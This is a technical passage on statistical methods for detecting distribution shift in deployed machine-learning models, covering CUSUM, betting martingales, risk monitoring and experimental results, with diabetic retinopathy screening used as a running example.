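Suppose the fault affects one hospital that supplies 5% of the photographs, and raises their scores by one standard deviation. The target distribution for the whole stream is then a mixture, 95% old and 5% new. Its divergence from the source has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 0.00194. The law then gives a delay of about 4,740 cases, and the finer approximation gives roughly 1,100.

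Under the law, a CUSUM on that hospital's photographs alone needs 18 of them to raise an alarm, by which time about 370 photographs have arrived in all. Under the finer approximation, it needs 15, or 300 in all. Monitoring the subgroup separately therefore cuts the delay by a factor of about 13 under the law and nearly 4 under the finer approximation.

These figures allow one false alarm per 10,000 of the hospital's own photographs, or one per 200,000 overall. If twenty hospitals of this size each had their own CUSUM, together they would raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 photographs overall. The comparison therefore already includes the added delay from not knowing which hospital will fail. If the analyst does know, a run length of 500 of the hospital's own photographs is enough, and the delay predicted by the law falls to 12 of them, or 250 photographs overall.

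When the subgroup's share π is small, the mixture's divergence is roughly proportional to π², so the delay the law predicts on the whole stream grows as 1/π². On the subgroup's own stream, the delay grows as 1/π. The sample sizes of fixed tests scale in the same way. At a share of 1%, the finer approximation gives a delay of about 5,000 cases on the whole stream. False alarms come every 10,000 cases on average, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of a fault.

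### When nobody knows what the shift will look like

In practice, Q is unknown. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proposes listing the distributions that might arise and running CUSUM for the least favourable ones. If every shift of at least half a standard deviation matters, the least favourable shift is exactly half a standard deviation. When the true shift is a full standard deviation, the CUSUM total rises by an average of 0.375 per case, instead of the 0.5 it would rise if Q were known, and the delay predicted by the law increases from 18 cases to 25.

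Overestimating the shift delays the alarm far more than underestimating it. If the analyst designs CUSUM for a shift of a full standard deviation and the true shift is half of one, each case adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. The total does not rise steadily and reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations. Designing for the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

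CUSUM controls only the average run length. Keeping the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm below α requires a different construction, which statisticians describe as a bet.

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new case before seeing it. The outcome multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor b(X), and the terms must be such that

E[b(X)] ≤ 1, if nothing has changed.

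No betting strategy can then make money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

If the analyst knew P and Q, the best factor would be Q(X)/P(X). The logarithm of the wealth would then grow by KL(Q ‖ P) per case after the shift. If the shift were present from the first case, an alarm would take about ln(1/α)/KL(Q ‖ P) cases, or about six for a shift of one standard deviation.

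This resembles the CUSUM law, and Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the link, which goes back to Lorden. If a new test starts at every case and an alarm is raised as soon as any test rejects, the average run length is at least 1/α. At α = 0.05, that guarantees an average of only 20 cases before a false alarm, which is useless for a hospital. A run length of 10,000 needs α = 0.0001 in each test, which gives the same 9.21 as in the law's numerator.

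### Betting on ranks

The factor Q(X)/P(X) is out of reach if nobody knows P. Conformal test martingales bet on ranks instead. (A martingale is the wealth of a gambler in a fair game.) If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank among all scores so far, whatever P is. The monitor converts this rank to a p-value between 0 and 1, with small values for unusual scores, and bets that small values will come up too often. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives as an example the factor

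b(p) = (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2).

With λ = 1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2.

Such a monitor reacts to any change that affects the scores. If labels are available, the bets can be more specific. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) multiplies the wealth of two gamblers. One bets on the labels themselves, and the other ranks each case only among cases with the same label, so a change in the class frequencies alone does not help the second gambler. An analyst can then see which gambler's wealth grew. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the scores so that the null hypothesis allows covariate shift. A change in the mix of photographs then counts as normal, as long as P(Y|X) stays the same.

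Ranking each score among all earlier ones has a flaw that researchers call contamination. Shifted scores join the pool, so later shifted scores look less unusual. Suppose a hospital has processed 1,000 ordinary photographs when a fault makes every new score higher than all the old ones. The first faulty photograph ranks above all the others. After 1,000 faulty photographs, half of the pool is faulty, and the next one can rank anywhere in the top half. After 9,000, the next one ranks on average at the 55th percentile, barely above the middle. If the shift is subtle and begins soon after launch, the monitor may never accumulate enough evidence for an alarm.

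### A fixed reference and a shift at an unknown time

One fix is to compare every new score with the same reference sample of n old scores, but a gambler could then grow rich without any shift. Let p̂ be the share of reference scores at or below the new one. If nothing has changed, p̂ should average ½. Because the sample only approximates P, the true average might be 0.51, and the gambler could profit by betting on the difference.

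A method from early 2026, the conditional conformal test martingale, therefore taxes every bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe it and improve on it. The factor is

b = 1 + κ(η(p̂ − ½) − |η|ε),

where η, between −1 and 1, is the direction and size of the bet, ε is a margin of error for the reference sample, and κ is a constant that keeps the wealth from going negative. A bet makes money on average only if the shift moves p̂ away from ½ by more than the tax. The strength of the signal is therefore

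Δ = |E[p̂] − ½| − ε, with the average of p̂ taken after the shift.

The tax adds up over a long quiet period. A gambler who keeps betting loses money steadily until the shift, and then has to win it back before the alarm can go off. Liu and colleagues prove that with a constant bet, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period, t₀, as it would in a CUSUM without the reset.

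Their solution is to divide the initial unit of money among many gamblers. Gambler s holds cash until case s, then starts to bet. The gambler who starts just after the shift has therefore lost nothing on earlier bets, but has only a small share of the initial money. The shares shrink about as slowly as they can while still adding up to 1, roughly as 1/(s ln² s). To make up for the small share and reach the alarm threshold, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth must grow by an extra ln t₀ + 2 ln ln t₀. Each gambler spreads money over all constant bets, so the user has no bet size to tune.

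The expected delay is then at most of order

Δ⁻² ln(1/(αΔ)) + Δ⁻² ln t₀.

The formula is useful for showing how the delay depends on the size of the shift, but its constants are too large to predict the delay itself. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 unshifted cases, with 1,000 reference cases, the full bound is about 15,700 cases, while the median delay in the simulation was 54.

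No method could remove the ln t₀ term, even with full knowledge of P and Q. The cases from number 10,000 to number 20,000 can be cut into 100 windows of 100. The monitor's probability of ever raising a false alarm must be at most 5%, so in at least one window the probability is at most 0.0005. If the shift begins at the start of that window, 100 shifted cases must raise the chance of an alarm there from 0.0005 to, say, one half. By the inequality in the proof, this takes a total divergence of at least 3.1, or 0.031 per case. A shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation produces less divergence than that. As t₀ increases, the stretch from t₀ to 2t₀ contains more windows, and each gets a smaller share of the 5% on average, so the evidence needed for an alarm must grow with ln t₀. CUSUM avoids the ln t₀ term because it is allowed to raise false alarms at a constant rate forever.

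### How long the alarms took

Liu and colleagues simulated normal scores with quiet periods of different lengths. The table gives median delays for their method, for the earlier method with a fixed reference, and for the standard method with a growing pool. The reference had 1,000 cases for the sudden shifts and 2,000 for the gradual drift.

| Shift | Quiet cases before it | Liu and colleagues | Earlier fixed reference | Growing pool |
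|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| | 4,000 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Drift of 0.015 per case | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |

The new method is no faster than the earlier one if the shift is present from the start, but it is two to four times as fast if the shift follows 4,000 cases without one. Doubling the shift from one standard deviation to two cuts its delay by less than half, whereas the CUSUM law would cut it to a quarter. The difference arises because the method uses ranks. A score far above every reference score has the same rank as one just above them, so there is a limit to how much evidence a single case can provide.

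Another experiment used real photographs from ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as noise, blur or snow to everyday images. The score was an image classifier's uncertainty. With a reference of 1,000 images and a shift after 8,000 clean ones, the new method took a median of 51 damaged images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier method and 264 for the growing pool. The earlier method was faster only when the shift came after just 125 clean images, taking 28 damaged images compared with 33 for the new method. Every image after the shift was damaged at the highest severity, so these delays are for large shifts that affect the whole population.

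### The floor set by the reference sample

The tax ε also limits which shifts the monitor can detect at all. Liu and colleagues take it from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, by which the distribution of n reference scores lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one everywhere, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043. (This 5% comes on top of α. With α = 0.05 as well, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.)

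Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of cases and used to have scores like everyone else's, so its p̂ averaged ½. Even if a fault pushes all its scores above every reference score, its average p̂ rises only to 1, and the overall average rises by 0.05 × ½ = 0.025. This is less than the tax, so with a typical reference sample Δ is negative and the guarantee does not cover the shift. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each new case costs the gambler more than it earns. The table shows how many reference cases bring ε down to the size of the signal.

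| Subgroup's share | Reference cases for the most extreme shift | Reference cases for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 185 | 680 |
| 5% | 2,950 | 10,900 |
| 1% | 73,800 | 272,000 |

A usable monitor needs more than these minimums, because at the minimums Δ is zero and the bound on the delay is infinite. With 10,000 reference cases, Δ for the most extreme shift in a 5% subgroup is 0.011. If delays grow as 1/Δ², the 54-case delay in the simulation would become roughly 20,000 cases.

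Separating the subgroup also lowers this floor. About 50 of 1,000 reference cases belong to the subgroup, and using only those gives a tax of 0.19. A shift of one standard deviation moves the subgroup's average p̂ by 0.26, which exceeds that tax, so these 50 cases can be enough to detect a shift that 10,000 mixed cases would miss.

The floor was visible in the ImageNet-C experiment. With only 100 reference images, ε was about 0.14, and both methods with a fixed reference often failed to detect a change in brightness within 2,000 images. The growing pool detected every kind of damage if at least 1,000 clean images came first, because those images had been added to its reference. When the shift is weak and the reference sample is small, contamination can therefore do less harm than keeping the reference fixed.

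The method and the data both limit how small a shift can be detected. With 1,000 reference cases, the random error in the average p̂ is only about 0.009. The method allows for a much larger error, 0.043, because it has to cover the worst error anywhere in the distribution. A movement of 0.025 is nearly three times the random error, so a more sensitive method might detect it. A shift of one standard deviation in the subgroup moves the average by only 0.013, which any method would find hard to distinguish from random error in the reference sample.

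Kuang and Xia (2026) offer one such sharper method in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. They derive the exact distribution of each new rank given the ranks before it, and report better detection than the earlier fixed-reference method. Their false-alarm guarantee holds on average over possible reference samples, so a hospital with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate. They also prove that at a fixed reference size, every method that makes no assumptions about P has a ceiling on its power. The CUSUM figures had no such ceiling because they were calculated as if P were known exactly.

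### Monitoring the risk itself

None of these input monitors can distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead monitor the model's losses on labelled cases. From the validation data they calculate an upper bound U on the old risk. From the labelled new cases they calculate a lower bound L on the new risk, which they update with every case and which holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

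L > U + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the tolerance. They usually give each of the two bounds half of the permitted false-alarm probability.

One experiment tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of several distortions, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human eye. Another experiment added fog to small colour photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

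The tolerance has a large effect on the delay. Suppose the error rate has risen from 10% at validation to 20%. The alarm requires proof that the new rate is above some threshold. Each labelled case provides evidence of at most the divergence between an error rate of 20% and one at that threshold. The same law gives the number of labels an ideal monitor needs. The table uses a false-alarm probability of 2.5% for the new cases. Its last column adds the 2.5 points of uncertainty that Podkopaev and Ramdas found with 1,000 validation cases.

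| Tolerance (points) | Labels needed if the old error rate is known | Labels needed if it comes from 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 165 |
| 2.5 | 165 | 408 |
| 5 | 408 | 1,770 |
| 7.5 | 1,770 | No alarm expected |

The delay depends on how far the error exceeds the tolerance. Close to the threshold, halving this margin roughly quadruples the delay. Uncertainty about the old error rate has exactly the same effect as extra tolerance. At the Indian programme's pace of about 400 graded images a quarter, a hospital with a tolerance of 5 points would need more than a year to confirm that its error rate had doubled. More validation cases would shorten this delay without requiring more labels after deployment.

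A monitor of the running risk, the average since deployment, has a further delay. If the error rises by r after t₀ good cases, the running risk exceeds the tolerance only after

t₀ × ε_tol / (r − ε_tol)

more cases. For a rise of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, this equals t₀. After a good year, the model would have to perform badly for another year before the monitor had anything to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, treat the problem as the detection of a change, which avoids averaging over the whole past. Their expected delay gets shorter as the rise in risk gets larger.

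### Few labels and many photographs

Labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues stretch them with a second model. In prediction-powered risk monitoring, this model supplies provisional labels for many unlabelled cases, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. At each step, the estimate of the risk is

η × (average provisional loss on unlabelled cases) + (average of true loss − η × provisional loss on labelled cases).

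The provisional losses cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is. A good second model reduces the random error. If each step has n labelled and N unlabelled cases, and ρ is the correlation between the provisional and the true loss, the best choice of η multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N).

With one label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, a correlation of 0.5 removes 23% of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes 76%. When the margin above the tolerance is small, the delay shrinks by about the same percentage. The second model has to detect the first one's mistakes. If a model grades its own answers right or wrong, it always marks them right, so the provisional loss is always zero and the delay does not shrink. For self-grading, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a loss based on the model's confidence.

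The measured gains from prediction-powered monitoring are modest. In a test on photographs with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, or at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model, and the monitor with only the true labels at about step 530. These monitors had a fairly generous total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

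Whether to watch photographs or labels depends on how much evidence each provides and how often it arrives. If a fault moves every photograph's score by one standard deviation and doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, each photograph provides 0.5 units of divergence and each label 0.044. For a run length of 10,000 observations, the law gives a delay of 18 cases for CUSUM on the photographs and 207 labels for CUSUM on the labels. If specialists label one case in 16, collecting 207 labels takes about 3,300 cases.

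This comparison holds only for a fault that affects both the photographs and the error rate. A hospital can monitor both by steadily labelling a small number of cases, to detect changes that the photographs do not show, such as a new referral rule, and ordering extra labels when the photographs change. After an alarm at case 18, a single test on the next 69 labelled photographs would have 80% power to confirm that the error rate had doubled. The hospital could therefore know after fewer than 100 cases instead of 3,300.

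## Experiments: shifts across the whole population

Nobody knows the size of a shift in deployment, so experimenters alter a dataset by a chosen amount and count how often a test detects the change.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. They took two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), and altered the test images in ten ways. Three alterations added different amounts of random noise to the pixels, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images by different amounts. One made adversarial changes, which are tiny edits calculated to make a classifier fail. One removed some of the images of a single class. The last two both transformed the images and changed the mix of classes.

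Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images, and the tests received between 10 and 10,000 new images. Every combination ran on five random splits of the data, at a significance level of 5%.

The tests differed mainly in how they reduced an image to a few numbers. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of the existing classifier did best overall, detecting 70% of the shifts with 1,000 images. The best MMD test, which used an untrained network to compress each image to 32 numbers, detected 61%. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 51%. It was especially weak on small samples, detecting 1% of shifts with 10 images and 21% with 100, partly because half of the images were used to train it.

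The table shows how often the winning test detected a shift.

| New images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium shifts | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large shifts | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% affected | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% affected | 28% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% affected | 41% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The first three rows differ in the kind of change as well as the amount, because Rabanser and colleagues counted the removal of a class as small, adversarial changes as medium and both combinations of changes as large. Noise alone gives a cleaner comparison. With 1,000 images, the test detected the weakest noise 10% of the time, noise ten times as strong 23%, and noise a hundred times as strong 87%.

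The winning method did well partly because many of the shifts chosen for the comparison changed what the classifier predicted. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams, tests on the model's outputs detected 25% of the shifts. Tests on image summaries detected at least 80%, unless the network that made the summaries had random weights.

### Does a random 10% behave like a subgroup?

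If an experimenter damages a random share π of the images, the pooled distribution changes by

Q − P = π (P_damaged − P).

This has the same form as the equation for a shift within a subgroup, so the experiment reproduces the dilution in pooled data.

Damaging random images only partly imitates a broken camera at one hospital. The hospital's patients share a camera and a hospital name in their records, but the damaged images had nothing in common before the damage. Nobody could monitor these images separately, so the experiment cannot measure how much a hospital gains by monitoring each subgroup. Random damage also spreads the extra errors evenly across all subgroups, while a broken camera would confine them to one hospital.

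### The measured curves and the inverse-square rule

Reducing the affected share from 100% to 10% cuts the distance between the old and new data to a tenth, so the 1/δ² rule predicts that a test will need 100 times as many cases. One comparison in the table above matches this prediction. The test detected 64% of shifts from 100 images when the alteration affected all of them, and needed 10,000 images to detect 66% when it affected a tenth. The ratio is smaller at lower detection rates. To detect 54% of shifts, the test needed 1,000 images when a tenth were affected and somewhere between 20 and 50 when all were, so it needed 20 to 50 times as many.

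These rows are an imperfect check because "10%" meant different things for different alterations. Whatever the setting, one of the combined shifts always transformed half of the images, and the other kept only a single class. These two shifts account for roughly 18 of the 25 points in the 10% row at 100 images. For class removal, the setting was the share of that class removed, so "10%" meant about 1% of all images.

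*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) replicates much of the experiment and reports results for each alteration separately. Its detection rates were within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original rates on average. The table shows the smallest sample at which the median p-value of a pixel-by-pixel Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fell below 0.05. The predictions are calculated from the figure for 100%.

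| Share affected | Noise, measured | Noise, predicted | Transformed images, measured | Transformed images, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | – | 200 | – |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 500 | 800 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | Over 10,000 | 20,000 |

The experiment used no sample sizes between 1,000 and 10,000, so a true requirement of 5,000 would appear as 10,000. Given such coarse steps, the measurements fit the rule well.

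Detection delays can follow the same pattern. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) simulates a monitor that can collect only a few labels, so it needs a method for selecting where to collect them. The relation between input and outcome changes suddenly in 1% of the input area, by 1 to 3 standard deviations of the noise. The measured delays below are for a test function with two inputs, and the predictions are calculated starting from the largest drift.

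| Size of drift (standard deviations) | Measured delay (time steps) | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 18 | – |
| 2.5 | 25 | 26 |
| 2.0 | 41 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 68 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 120 | 160 |

The delay differs clearly from the prediction only for the weakest drift, where it is shorter than predicted. The CUSUM law similarly overestimated the delay for small shifts.

When drift is gradual, the detection delay instead shrinks in proportion to 1/δ. Singh used census records of about 30,000 people and raised their ages by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years over ten days. Each day, several detectors compared a new batch of 200 records with the reference data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised its first alarm after an average of 7.4, 4.2, 2.2 and 2.0 days respectively. If the ages rose at a steady rate, they had gone up by 3.7, 4.2, 3.3 and 4.0 years by then, so the alarm came at a drift of about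 four years regardless of the eventual total. For a fixed batch size, the smallest detectable shift is also fixed, and a drift twice as fast reaches it in half the time.

The rule applies to the distance between the distributions that the test compares, not to the strength of the noise. In *Failing Loudly*, the test compared distributions of the classifier's outputs. It needed 10,000 images to detect medium noise 37% of the time, but exceeded that rate for strong noise with about 30. The medium noise was ten times weaker, yet the test needed over 300 times as many images, well above the 100 times that the rule would predict if it applied to noise strength. Weakening the noise tenfold can shrink the distance between the output distributions by much more than a factor of ten, because a classifier may barely react to faint noise.

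### When more data stops helping

The rule also assumes that the shift is the only difference between the new data and the old. Pullu and colleagues tested this in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave each row an artificial label and, partway through the table, changed how they generated the labels. The inputs stayed the same, so this was a concept shift, and the tests could detect it only because they compared the labels as well as the inputs.

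In the strong version, about 26% of the labels were expected to differ from those under the old rule once the change was complete, compared with 1.4% in the weak version. The table was divided into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows, and a fast approximation of MMD compared each block with 100,000 reference rows. It raised alarms in 80% of the blocks with a strong shift and 3% of the blocks without a shift, but detected none of the weak shifts.

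The weak shift went undetected because of ordinary variation between blocks, not random sampling error. It raised the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points, while the random error in that share from 100,000 rows is only 0.13 points. But one block from before the shift, which seems to have covered a different part of the day's traffic, scored about 20 times the average for unshifted blocks. Pullu and colleagues based the alarm threshold on the scores before the shift, so this one block pushed it up to about 15 times the average. MMD² is a squared distance, so a shift 18 times weaker gives a signal about 320 times smaller. More rows would reduce the random error but would not remove the daily traffic pattern.

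The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests had the opposite problem and raised an alarm in every block, whether or not the data had shifted. This happened because some columns held identification numbers, which differed between the start of the reference table and the start of each block. A hospital that compared file numbers along with its photographs would get false alarms for the same reason.

### Detectron

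Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron for much smaller samples. It trains new models to agree with the deployed model on the source data but contradict it on the new cases. This is difficult on familiar cases, because a model that has learned the source data well tends to give the same answer as the deployed model. On unfamiliar cases the source data constrain the answer less, so a new model can contradict the deployed one with little loss of agreement on the source data.

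The test works as follows:

1. Take the deployed model f, its labelled training data and a small set of n new cases without labels.
2. Train a model to give the right answers on the training data and any answer other than f's on the new cases.
3. Set aside the new cases on which the two models now disagree. Train another model to disagree on the rest, and continue for up to five models.
4. Record the share of new cases on which at least one model disagreed with f.
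5. Do the same with 100 sets of n source cases that f has not seen. Raise an alarm if the share for the new cases is higher than 95% of the shares for these sets.

Step 2 gives each new case a weight of 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all n new cases counts for less than classifying one more source case correctly. The new model should therefore not lose accuracy on source cases in order to disagree more. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than five percentage points.

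Detectron trains its models on the same new cases that it tests, which would normally cause false alarms. Step 5 prevents this by treating source cases in exactly the same way. Detectron can therefore test all the new cases, whereas a classifier two-sample test has to set some aside for training. A second version of Detectron replaces the share of disagreements with the entropy, or uncertainty, of the models' combined prediction, and compares source and new cases with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

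Ginsberg and colleagues used three real shifts rather than simulated ones. The first dataset, CIFAR-10.1, is a later set of photographs that other researchers collected by almost the same procedure as CIFAR-10. The second contains images of tissue from several hospitals, and the third contains records of heart patients from several countries. The table gives the power of the entropy version at a 5% false-alarm rate, estimated from 100 samples of each size. The last column shows the best of the seven rival methods in each row.

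| Data | New cases | Detectron | Tests on model outputs | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 7% | 33% |
| | 20 | 56% | 5% | 52% |
| | 50 | 92% | 12% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 16% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 38% | 62% |
| | 50 | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| | 20 | 88% | 22% | 51% |
| | 50 | 100% | 46% | 98% |

With ten tissue images, Detectron had more than twice the power of any other method. Its lead on the smallest CIFAR-10.1 samples is within the margin of error, which is about five points for each figure. On the heart data, Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used decision trees while the other methods used a neural network, so the type of model may explain part of the gap.

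Training five models on CIFAR-10 takes just under two minutes on one graphics processor, so the 100 calibration rounds take about three hours. But a hospital can run them before deployment.

The evidence that Detectron finds *only* harmful shifts is weaker. All three shifts lowered the deployed model's accuracy, so the table measures how often Detectron detects harmful shifts but not how often it would raise an alarm over harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that Detectron can miss a harmful shift if the deployed model belongs to a model class that is too simple.

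### A detector based on confidence

Detectron must train new models for every test. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) avoids this by tracking only the deployed model's confidence. The method uses a large source sample to find ten confidence thresholds and, for each one, a lower bound on the share of ordinary images that should exceed it. If clearly fewer images in a new window do so, it raises an alarm. It needs to store only these ten pairs of numbers. With a million source images and a window of 10, a check took 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 97 seconds for Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs.

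The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two sets of difficult natural images. The main measure was the AUC, here the chance that a shifted window of images scores higher than an unshifted one. For a standard network, ResNet50, the method's average AUC was 0.78 with windows of 10 images and 0.95 with windows of 50, while the tests on outputs reached 0.61 and 0.87. Both methods were almost perfect with 1,000 images.

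The confidence method's advantage depends on the window size. One of the mildest shifts shrank the photographs to 90% of their size and lowered the network's accuracy by 1.8 points. With 50 images, the confidence method had the higher AUC, 0.81 against 0.61, but with 200 images the tests on outputs did better, 0.91 against 0.76. The basic confidence method also detects only falls in confidence. Detecting a shift that made the model wrongly more confident would require a second set of bounds, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe but did not need in their experiments.

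### Choosing a window

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares detectors from two publicly available software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. The study trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then tested them on photographs from two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. The detectors worked on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs.

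Detection generally improved as the window grew, but by very different amounts for different detectors. The Cramér–von Mises test was reliable with only 16 photographs. It is similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but adds up the gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest. A detector based on the Hellinger distance performed poorly with 16 photographs and improved with larger windows. A single detector could also do well with one network or collection and badly with another. Window size alone therefore does not predict success, because the network's features determine how far apart the old and new photographs appear.

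Larger windows also take longer to fill, and the measured computing times don't include that wait. If a shift begins halfway through a window, it affects only half of the cases, and by the inverse-square rule a test then needs about four times as many cases to detect it. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more generally that sudden changes call for smaller windows than slow changes do, so a test's result depends on a window size chosen before anyone knows which kind of change will occur.

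Checking photographs one at a time avoids the wait, but it worked poorly. The six methods tested from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted photographs, they also flagged at least 83% of the ordinary ones.

The window experiment counted alarms only on shifted windows, so a detector that raised alarms too readily would look good. Singh's simulation shows how frequent false alarms can be. It tested the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, which sorts cases into bins and adds up the differences between old and new shares. Companies often raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. With no drift and 50 cases a day, this threshold triggered an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. This happens because the threshold is fixed, while the index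 produced by chance is larger in smaller samples. With ten bins, a large reference sample and n new cases, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases.

In the same simulation, MMD, by contrast, gave almost no false alarms but never detected even the 20-year rise in age, probably because the unchanged features dominated the distances between records.

### Artificial damage and real change

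All these power figures are for shifts that the experimenters chose, and whether they carry over to a hospital depends on how closely artificial damage resembles what happens to real photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines this for models that label every part of an image, such as a street scene. On average, performance under artificial damage correlated strongly with performance under real bad conditions. Performance under artificial snow was a good predictor of performance in real snow, but artificial fog and brightness changes were poor predictors for their real equivalents.

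That study concerns the accuracy of models, and a monitor's power could transfer better or worse. In a rough comparison from the experiments above, tests on a classifier's outputs with 50 images detected 47% of the artificial shifts in *Failing Loudly*, but the same kind of test detected CIFAR-10.1 only 12% of the time. The gap partly reflects size, because some of the artificial shifts were very large. Still, a hospital that chose its sample size based on the 47% figure would probably collect too few photographs to detect a shift as subtle as one caused by a new round of data collection.

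The same corruption can harm some models much more than others, and stronger corruption does not always do more harm. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added the same noise to ImageNet photographs for three networks. At a medium-high noise level, ResNet50 lost 12 points of accuracy, MobileNetV3 lost 23 and a small vision transformer lost 53. ResNet50 also did slightly better on photographs rotated by 25 degrees than on those rotated by 20.

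Some detectable shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

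To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the paper suggests using the classifier that tells old images from new to pick out the images that look most typical of the new data. A person labels those few, and the hospital checks the deployed model on them. In the paper's experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, the check can overstate the overall damage because the chosen images are the most unusual ones. If a fault raises the error from 8% to 50% in a tenth of the images, the overall error is about 12%, but a sample of the most unusual images would show an error near 50%.

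## Experiments: when the mix of subgroups changes

An experimenter creates a subgroup composition shift by changing only which images go into the new sample, whereas the shifts in the last section came from damaging images or swapping in images from elsewhere. Koch and colleagues did this with their 130,486 retinal photographs, which the company EyePACS collected from 31,805 patients in California. Each photograph came with the patient's sex and ethnicity, a rating of its quality, and a note of any other eye diseases, such as cataract or glaucoma.

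### Who the grading model works for

Koch and colleagues first trained a grading model on 78,126 of the photographs and tested it on 26,150 others. The model's sensitivity is the share of eyes needing a specialist that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other eyes that it does not flag.

| Group | Share of photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy over five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
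| Everybody | 100% | 66% | 98% | 87% |
| Latin American | 70% | 66% | 98% | 87% |
| White | 11% | 54% | 99% | 90% |
| Indian | 5% | 79% | 96% | 81% |
| Native American | 1% | 50% | 96% | 82% |
| Female | 60% | 66% | 98% | 88% |
| Other eye diseases present | 10% | 82% | 96% | 84% |
| Image quality only "adequate" | 40% | 66% | 97% | 84% |

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a sensitivity of 66% is too low for clinical use. They built the model to study shifts rather than for commercial use.

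Sensitivity ranges from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, but the lowest figure, for Native American patients, is imprecise. The other numbers in its row imply that only about 45 of that group's test photographs showed disease serious enough for referral, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap between White and Indian patients is much more reliable because it is based on a few hundred diseased eyes in each group.

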